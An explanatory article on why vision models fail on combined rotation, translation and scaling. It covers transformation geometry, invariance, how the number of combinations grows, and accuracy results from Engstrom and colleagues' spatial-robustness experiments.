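# How vision models fail on combinations of rotation, translation and scaling

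## Rotation, translation, scaling and what it means to generalise across them

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an object's name, a box around the object, a description in words or sometimes a new image. Cameras and objects move, so the same object appears at many angles, positions and sizes. The simplest of these changes are rotation, translation (a shift without turning) and scaling (a change of size). Researchers often test models on them one at a time, but they occur together in ordinary pictures, and a model that handles each one alone may still fail on the combination.

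Suppose a classifier, which is a model that picks one name from a fixed list, correctly labels a photograph of an upright, centred school bus. It still does so when the picture is tilted by 25 degrees, when the bus is near the left edge, or when the bus is a third of its usual size, but it answers "snowplough" when all three changes are made at once. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern with rotation and translation. Some test images were classified correctly under every rotation alone and every shift alone, but misclassified when the two were combined. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that Google's Inception-v3 classifier named a school bus correctly from the front but misnamed it when it was flipped over or too close to the camera, in both real photographs and computer renderings. Newer models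 still have trouble with geometry. The vision-language models (systems that answer questions about images in words) tested in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) were nearly perfect on rescaled letters of familiar scripts, but poor at recognising that one picture was a rotated copy of another.

### What a transformation does to an image

An image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has a position (x, y). A geometric transformation is a rule that sends each position to a new one and carries the colour along. With the origin at the centre of the image, the three rules are:

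- Translation by (a, b): x′ = x + a, y′ = y + b
- Rotation by an angle θ: x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ, y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ
- Uniform scaling by a factor s: x′ = s·x, y′ = s·y

Scaling is uniform when both directions get the same factor. Rotating, then scaling, then shifting gives

x′ = s(x cos θ − y sin θ) + a
y′ = s(x sin θ + y cos θ) + b

or, in shorthand, x ↦ sRx + t, where x is now the whole position, R stands for the rotation and t for the shift (a, b). Any such mixture is a similarity transformation. It preserves angles, so a square remains a square. Four numbers fix it (s, θ, a and b), and mathematicians therefore say that it has four degrees of freedom. An affine transformation also allows shear and unequal scaling of the two axes, and has six, by the count in the University of Washington's *Transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

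Rotating a point 80 pixels to the right of the centre, at (80, 0), by 30 degrees moves it to (69.3, 40). Scaling by one half then moves it to (34.6, 20), and a shift of (30, 10) moves it to (64.6, 30). If the shift comes first, the point ends at (45.1, 31.8), because the rotation and scaling also turn and halve the shift. Rotation and uniform scaling about the same centre give the same result in either order, but changing the order of either one and a translation generally changes the result. A description such as "30 degrees, half size, 30 pixels right" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the order. Engstrom and colleagues rotated about the centre first and then shifted, with no scaling, so three numbers described each of their test images: the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts.

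Software usually applies the rule in reverse. For each pixel of the new image, it computes which point of the old image belongs there. That point generally falls between pixels, so the program blends the neighbouring colours, a step called interpolation or resampling.

Objects can also turn in depth, which the formulas do not cover. Alcorn and colleagues described the pose of a three-dimensional model by six numbers, three for rotation and three for position, where distance from the camera takes the place of size. Turning the object about the line of sight roughly rotates the picture. Any other turn brings a hidden side of the object into view, and no rule for moving the original picture's pixels can produce that side.

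### Invariance and equivariance

If a cup moves 30 pixels to the right, a classifier should still answer "cup", and a detector, which draws a box around the object, should move its box 30 pixels to the right. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses these two cases to distinguish invariance, where the output stays the same when the input changes, from equivariance, where the output changes in a matching, predictable way.

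*Harmformer* (Karella, Harmanec and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a function f as equivariant to a set of transformations if, for each transformation A of the input, there is a corresponding transformation B of the output such that f(A(x)) = B(f(x)) for every input x. Invariance is the special case in which B leaves the output unchanged. Neither property is better in itself. For example, a program that estimates how far a photograph is tilted would be useless if it were invariant to rotation.

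Networks often build invariance out of equivariance. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so shifting the image shifts the layer's map of responses. Adding up the map over all positions discards the location, so the total doesn't depend on where the object was. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) sets out this argument and explains that it fails for many real networks because they skip positions between layers.

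They also distinguish full translation invariance, where a system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, from partial invariance, where it does so only for patterns that were in its training set or resemble them. Augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the training images, can produce partial invariance without full invariance. A model that correctly classifies shifted buses in familiar poses may have learned only partial invariance.

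### Three failures that share a name

Combinatorial generalisation has no agreed definition, as *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes, and some authors use it interchangeably with compositional generalisation. For rotation, translation and scaling, "compositional failure" refers to at least three separate findings.

One finding is that accuracy is lower on images that are tilted, shifted and shrunken than on images with only one of these changes. This finding does not depend on what the training data contained. Some drop is also expected. Suppose a model gets every original image right, and each transformation alone makes it get a tenth of them wrong. If those errors are statistically independent, the model will get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the images right when all three transformations are applied. Only a score well below that, such as 50 per cent, would show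 special difficulty with the combination.

Generalising can also mean handling combinations held out of the training data. A factor is one thing that varies between images, such as angle, position or size. A combination is held out if it never appeared in training, although each of its factor values did. In an example from Schott and colleagues, a model is trained on small hearts and large squares, then tested on small squares and large hearts. With angle and size, the training images might contain small upright buses and large tilted ones, and the test a small tilted bus. A model fails in this sense when it handles the familiar pairings but does poorly on the new one.

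The definition in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) requires that training and test sets have no combination of factors in common. That condition alone would also allow a test on a size that no training image had, since every combination with that size is new. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also require every individual value to appear in at least one training combination. They point out that otherwise the test would be of an unseen value rather than an unseen pairing.

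Researchers also speak of compositional failure when a model can carry out operations singly but not in a new sequence. Tests of this kind require the model to produce the transformed picture. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which a model receives a grid of objects and a code for the operations to apply, and must output the resulting grid. A model that has learned "rotate" and "translate" ought to manage "rotate twice" or "rotate and translate". In some of the tests, models train on single operations and some pairs, then face unseen pairs. In others, they face sequences of three. Order matters, as it does in the formulas, so "move up, then rotate" and "rotate, then move up" are different tasks.

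Recognising a transformed image and predicting what a transformation will produce are separate abilities, even for a single operation. Many of the vision-language models tested in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) could read a text image both as given and after a 180° rotation, but almost never predicted the rotated version from the original. Classifiers only label images, so they cannot fail at carrying out a sequence of transformations.

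Some experiments mix these meanings. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on images with one alteration each, such as blur, inverted colours or a 90-degree rotation, and tested them on 160 sequences of two to six alterations. The result is an accuracy score for joint changes, but it also measures generalisation to held-out combinations, because the training data deliberately excluded the mixtures.

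Failure on combinations differs from failure on an out-of-range value, meaning a single value outside the range seen in training. Sethi and colleagues trained image generators on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels and then asked for radii of up to 30. A radius of 25 is out of range whatever the circle's position, so a model that gets it wrong is failing on size alone. Values between the training values, such as a radius of 12.5, are a separate and usually easier test. Angles are a special case because they wrap around. The same study trained on angles from 45 to 315 degrees, so every angle left out is within 45 degrees of the training range, whereas sizes have no such limit.

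The distinction affects how to interpret a failure. If the shrunken, tilted, shifted bus is smaller than any bus in training, the model may fail because of its size alone. An experimenter can check this by also testing the small upright bus. This is harder with models trained on photographs from the web, because nobody has recorded the angle, position and size of each object. Alcorn and colleagues could say that an overturned bus is unlike the training images, but not whether a particular angle, a particular distance or only their combination was new.

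### Random and worst-case accuracy

A range of transformations, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to a tenth of the image, produces many possible test images from each original. Random accuracy is the share of originals that the model gets right when the tester applies one randomly chosen transformation to each. Worst-case accuracy is the share that the model gets right under every transformation in the range.

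To find the most damaging transformation of each image, Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 versions in all, and checked whether the model got any of them wrong. They also used a smaller search, worst-of-k, which draws k transformations at random and keeps the one the model handles worst. With k = 1, this measures accuracy under random transformations, and as k grows, the result approaches that of the full search. A coarse search can miss a damaging transformation, so the measured worst-case accuracy is only an upper limit on the true one.

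Random accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. If a model misclassifies every image at 8 of the 775 settings, its random accuracy over the grid is about 99 per cent, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Random accuracy is the better measure for a photo library, where an occasional wrong label does little harm. Worst-case accuracy is the better measure for a system that classifies the same object at many angles in a row, or one that somebody may try to fool.

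Worst-case accuracy is also biased as a way to study combinations. The joint search includes every pure rotation and every pure shift, so its result can never be higher than the result for either one alone, and only the size of the drop is informative.

Azulay and Weiss used another measure, the probability that the model's top answer changes when the image moves by one pixel. It reflects stability rather than correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times counts as stable.

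### Confounds

Transforming an image changes more than its geometry, and with photographs, several of the other changes can be mistaken for a failure to handle the geometry. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) argues that only controlled experiments can show which cue a network relies on. Its test collection includes plain line drawings that are translated, rotated in the plane and rescaled.

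Cropping is the most obvious complication. A shifted or rotated picture loses whatever leaves the frame, so a model may fail because, for example, the front half of a bus is missing. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their tests on a larger black canvas to avoid cropping, and the models remained vulnerable. Azulay and Weiss shrank each image and placed it inside a larger black frame before moving it. This preserves the whole picture, but the test then effectively combines translation and scaling.

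Black corners appear when a rotated rectangle no longer fills its frame. They look unlike most training photographs and also reveal the angle. Filling them with a mirror image of the picture replaces one artefact with another. Engstrom and colleagues found that models trained with one kind of filling lost accuracy on the other. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) instead crops to the largest upright rectangle that fits inside the rotated picture. For a square image turned by 45 degrees, that rectangle has sides about 0.71 times the original, so resizing it to the network's usual input enlarges everything by about 1.4 and adds unintended scaling to the rotation.

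Resampling an image can blur it. A 30-degree rotation blends the colours of nearly every pixel, but a quarter turn or a shift by a whole number of pixels needs no blending. Comparing shifts with rotations is therefore partly a comparison of sharp images with blurred ones. Rotating, shrinking and shifting an image in three separate steps can blur it three times. Working out the combined formula first and resampling once avoids the repeated blurring. Shrinking also removes detail permanently. JPEG compression stores photographs in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and Woehrer showed that networks learned to read the rotation angle from the faint tilted grid those blocks leave behind. Saving each rotated training image again as a JPEG suppressed this cue.

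The background can help a classifier identify an object or cause it to make a mistake. For example, a classifier may label an image "school bus" because it shows a road. Alcorn and colleagues therefore put their objects on a plain background, which isolates them but makes the picture unnatural.

Finally, rotation may change the right answer. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a model that calls it a 9 is correct. Full invariance to rotation is a defect in this case. *RECON* (2025) explains that methods that treat all rotations alike give the two digits equivalent representations and struggle to tell them apart. Engstrom and colleagues kept their rotations within 30 degrees, where a 6 is still a 6. A test that covers the full circle has to drop such classes or score them separately.

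## How the space of combined transformations grows

Each factor that can vary multiplies the number of possible combinations of angle, position and size. The number of steps in a sequence makes no difference to the geometry, because any sequence of rotations, translations and uniform scalings has the same effect as one similarity transformation. The number of combinations grows fastest in scenes with several independently moving objects.

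### Settings and coverage

If each of d factors takes n values, there are n^d combinations. Two factors with ten values each give 100 combinations, and four give 10,000. If the factors have different numbers of values, the total is the product of those numbers. For example, Engstrom and colleagues searched 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings. The table below starts with their shifts and adds factors. The last column gives coverage, the share of all combinations that appears in the training data, when the training images span half the range of every factor.

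| Factors that vary | Settings per image | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical shift, 5 values each | 25 | 25% |
| The same, plus angle (31 values) | 775 | 12.5% |
| The same, plus size (11 values) | 8,525 | 6.25% |
| The same, plus the two extra numbers of an affine transformation (11 values each) | 1,031,525 | 1.6% |

For 10,000 test images, the 775 settings require 7.75 million predictions, and the affine grid requires about 10 billion. Engstrom and colleagues could search every setting for a test image because only three numbers described each setting. They ruled out this search during training because it would have multiplied the training time by roughly the size of the grid, easily a factor of 100 or 1,000.

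The same multiplication applies to benchmarks. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang et al., 2025) defines the variants of a test image as every combination of position, size, angle and background. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 112,896 positions, so with 10 sizes, 36 angles and 10 backgrounds it has about 406 million variants. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested 21 vision-language models on a benchmark of 428,000 images in total, and their results list position, orientation, size and context in separate columns.

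The same coverage figure can result from different sets of missing images. The 6.25 per cent in the table, for example, could come from dividing the range of each of the four factors into a trained half and an untrained half. This makes sixteen equal blocks, and the training data fill one. Of the other fifteen, four have one out-of-range factor, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. Every untrained block therefore contains out-of-range values, and a model that fails there may simply be failing on an unfamiliar size or angle.

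Suppose that the training images start from an upright, centred object of normal size and vary one factor at a time, with ten values per factor. That gives 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 settings out of 10,000, or 0.37 per cent, about a seventeenth of the coverage in the first design. Every value of every factor still appears in training, so the remaining 9,963 settings are all held-out combinations. In general this design needs 1 + d(n − 1) settings, so each new factor adds n − 1. If the training set also includes every setting in which two factors differ from the starting point, the total rises to 523, or 5.23 per cent.

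Experimenters have chosen different points between these extremes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, compare several earlier designs. Schott and colleagues, for example, trained on a random 70 per cent of all combinations, while another group required only that every value appear somewhere in the training set. Sethi and colleagues varied coverage separately from the number of images per combination, because a dataset can grow without adding new combinations. According to *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), many plausible object-attribute pairings are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

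### Why a chain of steps collapses into one

Suppose a first step scales by s₁, rotates by R₁ and shifts by t₁, and a second step uses s₂, R₂ and t₂. The first step takes a point x to s₁R₁x + t₁. The second takes the result to

s₂R₂(s₁R₁x + t₁) + t₂ = (s₂s₁)(R₂R₁)x + (s₂R₂t₁ + t₂)

The right-hand side again has the form sRx + t, with s = s₂s₁, R = R₂R₁ and t = s₂R₂t₁ + t₂. The scales multiply, the angles add, and the second transformation scales and rotates the first translation before adding its own.

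The earlier example moved the point (80, 0) to (64.6, 30) by halving the size, rotating by 30 degrees and shifting by (30, 10). If a second step doubles the size, rotates by 60 degrees and shifts by (5, 0), the point ends at (17.7, 142.0). The formula combines the two steps into one, with a scale of 1, a rotation of 90 degrees and a shift of (17.7, 62.0). The rotation takes (80, 0) to (0, 80), and the shift takes that to the same endpoint, (17.7, 142.0).

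Each further step merges with this result in the same way, so although a chain of ten steps has forty adjustable numbers, its effect needs only four. MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, uses this property. According to its *Lazy Resampling* documentation, it writes each operation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices before applying the result to the image. Similarly, the module in *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) can crop, shift, rotate, scale and skew its input in one operation, for which a small network predicts six numbers.

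Longer chains can still reach more extreme values. An object shrunk ten times, each time to 80 per cent of its current size, ends at about 11 per cent of its original size. A model that handles one such step but fails after ten may be failing because the final size is out of range. The experimenter can check this by shrinking the object to the same final size in one step.

### Order and shear

Even when a sequence of transformations reduces to a single one, their order still affects the result. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 90 degrees about the origin and then shifting it by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), while the reverse order gives (0, 2).

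For flat images, however, order affects only the object's position. Swapping the two steps in the formula changes t but not the scale s₂s₁ or the total angle. A classifier that was fully invariant to translation would therefore give the same answer for both orders, provided that the whole object stayed in the frame. In three dimensions, order matters even for rotations alone. A quarter turn about the z-axis followed by one about the x-axis takes the point (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), but the opposite order takes it to (0, 1, 0).

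Unequal scaling enlarges the family of transformations. Stretching an upright square to twice its width gives a rectangle, which still has right angles. Rotating the square by 45 degrees before applying the same stretch gives a rhombus whose top and bottom angles are about 127 degrees. The combination shears the square, though neither operation does so alone, so allowing both rotation and unequal scaling requires the affine family. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a set of course notes, explains that fewer properties of a shape survive as the allowed transformations grow from rigid motions to similarities to affine transformations. Affine transformations preserve parallel lines but not angles.

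METR4202's *Homogeneous Coordinates*, a robotics tutorial that reprints part of a textbook by Hartley and Zisserman, explains why an affine transformation has two more degrees of freedom than a similarity transformation. Apart from the shift, every affine transformation consists of a rotation by some angle φ, a scaling by two different factors along the axes, a rotation back by φ, and a final rotation. The two additional numbers are φ, which sets the direction of the stretch, and the ratio of the two scaling factors. A chain of affine transformations can still be reduced to a single one, but describing it takes six numbers instead of the four needed for a similarity transformation.

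Some software offers horizontal shear and vertical shear as the two extra parameters, and a grid built from these contains near-duplicates. For example, a horizontal shear of 0.1 followed by a vertical shear of −0.1 is almost the same as a rotation of about 6 degrees, which the grid already includes under angle. The 1,031,525 settings would then produce a smaller number of clearly different images.

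### What resampling and cropping do to the collapse

The algebra applies to points on a continuous plane. On a pixel grid, two chains of transformations with the same combined formula can produce different images, because each resampling step loses some information.

Shifting a row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Shifting it by half a pixel with the usual blending gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Mathematically, two half-pixel shifts equal one whole-pixel shift, but here they spread a sharp dot over three pixels. Shrinking loses more, since reducing a 224 by 224 picture to a quarter of its width and height leaves only 3,136 of its 50,176 pixels.

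*Lazy Resampling* (Murray, Brown and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect by scaling chequerboards by 6/5 and then by 5/6. The two scalings cancel exactly mathematically, but the resulting images have moiré patterns (false coarse stripes) and a different distribution of brightness. Chequerboards are close to the worst case, as the paper acknowledges, and ordinary photographs suffer less.

Cropping can prevent a sequence of transformations from reducing to a single one, even when no pixel values are blended. If a picture moves 60 pixels to the right and then 60 pixels back, the total shift is zero, but the strip that left the frame has become padding. *Inverse Compositional Spatial Transformer Networks* (2016) describes this problem in networks that transform an image in several stages and pass the transformed picture from one stage to the next. If a later stage needs to zoom out, the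 pixels cropped earlier are no longer available. The paper proposes passing on the transformation's parameters instead, combining them, and keeping the original pixels until the end. In a medical imaging example from MONAI, a standard sequence of operations interpolates the data up to three times and crops it before a rotation that would have brought some of the discarded part back into view.

If an experimenter applies one, three or five transformations and saves the image after each, the five-step images differ from the one-step images in how often they were resampled as well as in geometry. Accuracy could then drop with more steps because of blur and missing borders. Resampling only once in every condition separates these effects from the effect of geometry.

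### Programs of operations

If a model instead receives a list of operations to carry out, m possible operations give m^k programs of length k. Eight operations give 64 programs of length two, 512 of length three and 262,144 of length six. The grid puzzles of Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, for example, test models on unseen sequences from this space.

Many of those programs have the same effect. Four operations that move an object one cell up, down, left or right on an unbounded grid give 4^10 = 1,048,576 programs of length ten. These programs lead to only 121 different positions, because exactly k moves can reach (k + 1)² positions. Adding a quarter turn about the centre as a fifth operation gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million programs. Each move takes the object at most one cell further from the centre, counting along rows and columns, and a quarter turn does not change that distance.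 After ten steps the object therefore has one of at most 221 positions and one of four orientations, giving at most 884 outcomes.

Only those outcomes matter for a classifier, because it receives the final picture and not the program. A model that must carry out the program could in principle first combine the operations into one transformation. If it applies them one by one, it has to keep track of k intermediate results, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer. Some operations, such as the blurring and inverted colours that Mason and colleagues mixed with rotations, do not fit the similarity formula because they cannot be reduced to an angle, a size and a shift.

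### Several objects and three dimensions

When a whole picture moves, four numbers describe the change however many objects it contains. When the objects move independently, each needs its own four, so n objects have 4n degrees of freedom. With ten values for each number, one object has 10^4 settings, two have 10^8 and three have 10^12. If the three objects are identical, swapping them gives the same picture, so the number of distinct scenes falls by a factor of six, to about 1.7 × 10^11.

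Invariance to similarity transformations of the whole picture still leaves a large space. According to METR4202, subtracting the degrees of freedom of a transformation from those of the configuration gives the minimum number of independent quantities that the transformation cannot change. For three objects this is 12 − 4 = 8. These eight quantities describe how the objects are arranged relative to one another, and at ten values each they allow 10^8 arrangements. A model that recognised one object perfectly in every setting would still need to separate the objects from each other, especially where one partly hides another.

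Describing a solid object's position and rotation in space takes six numbers. *Tangent Space Backpropagation* (2021) adds a seventh for scale, which gives ten million combinations at ten values each. A photograph from a single ordinary camera is not enough to determine all seven, because an object's outline in the picture stays the same if the object becomes twice as large and its centre moves twice as far from the camera along the same line of sight. A toy car nearby and a real car further away can look alike, and only the surroundings or the focus help to tell them apart.

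A transformation's degrees of freedom are a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformer networks to classify solid shapes represented as sets of points. In tests on ten categories of object, the networks became invariant to translation after seeing only a few transformed copies of each shape. Rotation required more copies, although both have three degrees of freedom. Rotation combined with translation, and both combined with scaling, were harder to learn than any of the three alone.

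### Yuille and Liu's argument about dataset size

*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), an opinion paper, makes the best-known claim that neural networks cannot handle this growth. Yuille and Liu imagined a computer graphics program that draws a single object using 13 parameters for the camera, lighting, texture and so on. With 1,000 values for each parameter, the program could draw 10^39 images, about 10^30 times as many as the largest dataset they knew of contained. By their estimate, a person sees about 10^9 images a year. Scenes with several objects, and objects that partly hide one another, add exponentially many more possible images.

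They concluded that a dataset large enough to represent the real world would have to be exponentially large, which is impractical. The standard method of training and testing on random samples assumes that the samples represent all the images the model will be used on. In a shorter version published in The Gradient, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, they asked how to train a model on a finite dataset so that it performs well on the vastly larger set of possible images, and how to test it when only a finite part of that set is available. They expected medical imaging to be an exception because an organ's surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum.

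Besides the count, the conclusion depends on the assumption that a network must see examples close to nearly every combination it will face. Yuille and Liu described a trained network as a "dictionary of templates", which can interpolate between the patterns in its training data but cannot go far beyond them. As evidence of poor coverage, they cited a test in which a detector's accuracy on a computer-generated sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewpoint. The argument also depends on whether networks can learn to "factorize" different visual properties, that is, to represent each one separately, which Yuille and Liu left open.

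Interpolation considerably reduces the number of images needed. If a network can interpolate between five values of each parameter, 13 parameters require about 1.2 billion images (5^13), which is within the range of web-scale datasets. But the requirement still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and 26 parameters would require about 1.5 × 10^18 images.

If a model could learn each factor separately, the number of training images it needs would not grow exponentially. For Yuille and Liu's renderer, varying one factor at a time takes 1 + 13 × 999 = 12,988 images, while covering every combination takes 10^39. Uselis and colleagues studied what must be true of a network for such a small training set to be enough. In their simplest case, each of k factors has two values, and the training set contains one starting combination plus k others that each differ from it in one factor.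 With 13 factors, that is 14 of 8,192 combinations. They proved that if a linear classifier labels every combination correctly, and does so consistently whichever such set it is trained on, the network's internal representation must be a sum of contributions, one per factor, in perpendicular directions. They found that several widely used image models partly have this structure, and that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

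The size of the space is least convincing as an explanation for failures in the simplest case, where one flat object rotates, moves and changes size. The exponent is then four, and ordinary augmentation can cover the grid of 8,525 settings. A class with 1,000 training images, each seen 100 times with a fresh random transformation, supplies 100,000 samples, or about 12 per setting. If a network trained this way still fails on combined transformations, the size of the space cannot fully explain the failure.

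## Accuracy when rotation, translation and scaling occur together

Engstrom and colleagues (2017, revised 2019) measured how far accuracy falls when rotation and translation occur together, and how much of the loss a network recovers by training on such images. The paper tests old networks and leaves out scaling, but unlike most newer tests, it gives scores for translation alone, rotation alone and both together, on the same images and over the same ranges.

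### Small rotations and shifts

The experiment used three standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which the network received at 299 by 299 pixels. A small convolutional network classified the digits, and residual networks, a standard design at the time, classified the photographs.

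The transformations were modest, with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels on the small images or 24 pixels on ImageNet (roughly a tenth of the image in each direction). Black pixels filled the gaps. The joint worst-case search used the full grid of 775 settings, and the separate searches used only its 25 shifts or its 31 angles. The table gives the results for networks with ordinary training. The rows marked "predicted" are calculated from the other rows, as explained in the next subsection.

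| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Random shift | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Random shift and rotation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| *Predicted from independent failures* | 95.0 | 72.0 | 65.5 |
| Worst shift | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Worst rotation | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Worst shift and rotation | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
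| *Predicted from independent failures* | 64.2 | 17.7 | 35.8 |

On MNIST, a random combined transformation lowers accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, but just 26 per cent of the digits are classified correctly at every setting in the full search. Most images fail at a small share of the settings, but about one in ten of the digits that the network classifies correctly before transformation fail at a fifth or more of them.

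Damaging transformations are easy to find. Trying ten random ones per image and counting the worst lowered accuracy to 73.3 per cent on MNIST, 20.1 on CIFAR-10 and 47.8 on ImageNet. The usual way to fool a network, which is to compute how its error changes with each adjustable number and move in the direction that increases the error, was less effective. After 200 steps on the angle and the two shifts, accuracy was still 62.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 63.1 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as under one random transformation.

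The error has many separate peaks as the transformation settings vary, so a search that climbs the nearest peak usually stops at a setting where the network still classifies the image correctly. A network can also misclassify a photograph at one angle and classify it correctly at angles on either side, so testing every tenth degree reveals little about the degrees between.

Engstrom and colleagues also found that training networks to withstand tiny changes to the value of every pixel did not make them robust to rotation and shift. On MNIST, a network trained this way had a worst-case accuracy of 1.2 per cent under rotation and shift, compared with 26.0 per cent for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained network had 6.0 per cent. Applying pixel changes on top of rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses.

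### Comparison with independent failures

Multiplying the separate survival rates, as in the earlier example with three transformations, gives a baseline for joint accuracy. Take worst-case accuracy on ImageNet. The network gets 76.0 per cent of unchanged images right and 60.4 per cent under the worst shift, so 79.5 per cent of its correct answers survive shifting. By the same reckoning 59.2 per cent survive rotation. If the two kinds of failure were independent, 0.795 × 0.592, or 47.1 per cent of the correct answers, would survive both, and that is 35.8 per cent of all images. In general the prediction is

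joint accuracy = (accuracy under shifts × accuracy under rotations) ÷ accuracy on unchanged images

Every measured value in the table is below its prediction. Worst-case accuracy is lower than predicted by 4 points on ImageNet, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 38 on MNIST.

These worst-case gaps overstate the difficulty of combinations, because the joint search has many more chances to find a failure. Of its 775 settings, 720 combine a nonzero shift with a nonzero rotation and appear in neither separate search. Suppose every setting independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing an error. About 78 per cent of images would be classified correctly at all 25 settings of one separate search, and 73 per cent at all 31 settings of the other. Multiplying these figures predicts a joint accuracy of 57 per cent. Only 0.04 per cent of images would be classified correctly at all 775 joint settings, even though no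 combination was harder than any single change. Neighbouring settings produce similar images, so the real effect is much smaller than in this example, but the table does not show how large it is.

Random accuracy avoids the problem because each image gets one transformation in every condition. By this measure, the shortfall is 2.1 points on ImageNet, less than 1 on MNIST and 11.1 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ImageNet network of that period therefore lost about as much accuracy on randomly rotated and shifted photographs as its separate losses from rotation and shifting imply, and only the CIFAR-10 network lost clearly more.

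Independence is only an assumption. A photograph that is hard to recognise when tilted is probably also hard to recognise when shifted, and the more the failures overlap, the higher the joint accuracy should be. Assuming the least possible overlap gives a firmer test. The share of images classified correctly throughout both separate searches would then be the sum of the two accuracies minus the accuracy on unchanged images. This minimum is 29.4 per cent on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Both measured joint accuracies are higher, so separate failures could account for them even if no image failed only in combination.

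On MNIST, the model correctly classifies at least 61.5 per cent of the digits under every tested shift alone and every tested rotation alone, but only 26.0 per cent under every tested combination of the two. So at least 35 of every 100 digits are misclassified only when shift and rotation occur together. This bound does not assume that shift errors and rotation errors are independent, but a finer grid of pure shifts and pure rotations might also have found an error for some of those digits.

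### Cropping and padding

Rotating and shifting an image together can push more of it out of the frame than either change alone, so accuracy could be lower on the combination even if the model has no difficulty with the geometry. Engstrom and colleagues check for this by testing images on a black canvas, using new networks trained on images with the same black border.

On CIFAR-10 the border raised worst-case accuracy under shifts from 66.2 to 83.4 per cent, so cropping probably caused much of the original loss there. Under rotations, worst-case accuracy fell from 24.7 to 12.4 per cent, and under both together it rose only from 2.8 to 6.6 per cent. Accuracy under random combinations of the two rose more, from 60.9 to 70.2 per cent, so cropping may account for part of the 11-point shortfall on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the networks with bordered images did worse in every test, with accuracies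 of 28.0 per cent under shifts, 23.8 under rotations and 15.4 under both.

The formula for independent failures predicts 11.3 per cent accuracy on the bordered CIFAR-10 images and 9.1 per cent on the bordered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is again below the prediction. Accuracy on ImageNet is 15.4 per cent, well above the prediction, which means that shifts and rotations tended to cause errors on the same photographs. Whether combinations are especially difficult on ImageNet therefore depends on how the experimenter handles the border.

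A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated and shifted images with the gaps filled in black reached 59.9 per cent worst-case accuracy on images filled the same way, but 40.6 per cent when a mirror image of the picture filled the gaps. Training on a random mixture of the two fillings gave 57.0 and 52.6 per cent respectively. Part of what a network learns from augmentation is evidently specific to black corners.

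### What training recovered

One remedy was data augmentation, which gave each image a random rotation and shift at every training step, drawn from the same range as the test. Worst-of-10 training instead drew ten random transformations of each image, ran the network on all of them, and trained on the one with the highest error. This took roughly six times as long as ordinary training, rather than ten times, because finding the hardest example requires only the forward pass, the faster part of a training step.

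| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10, with voting | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

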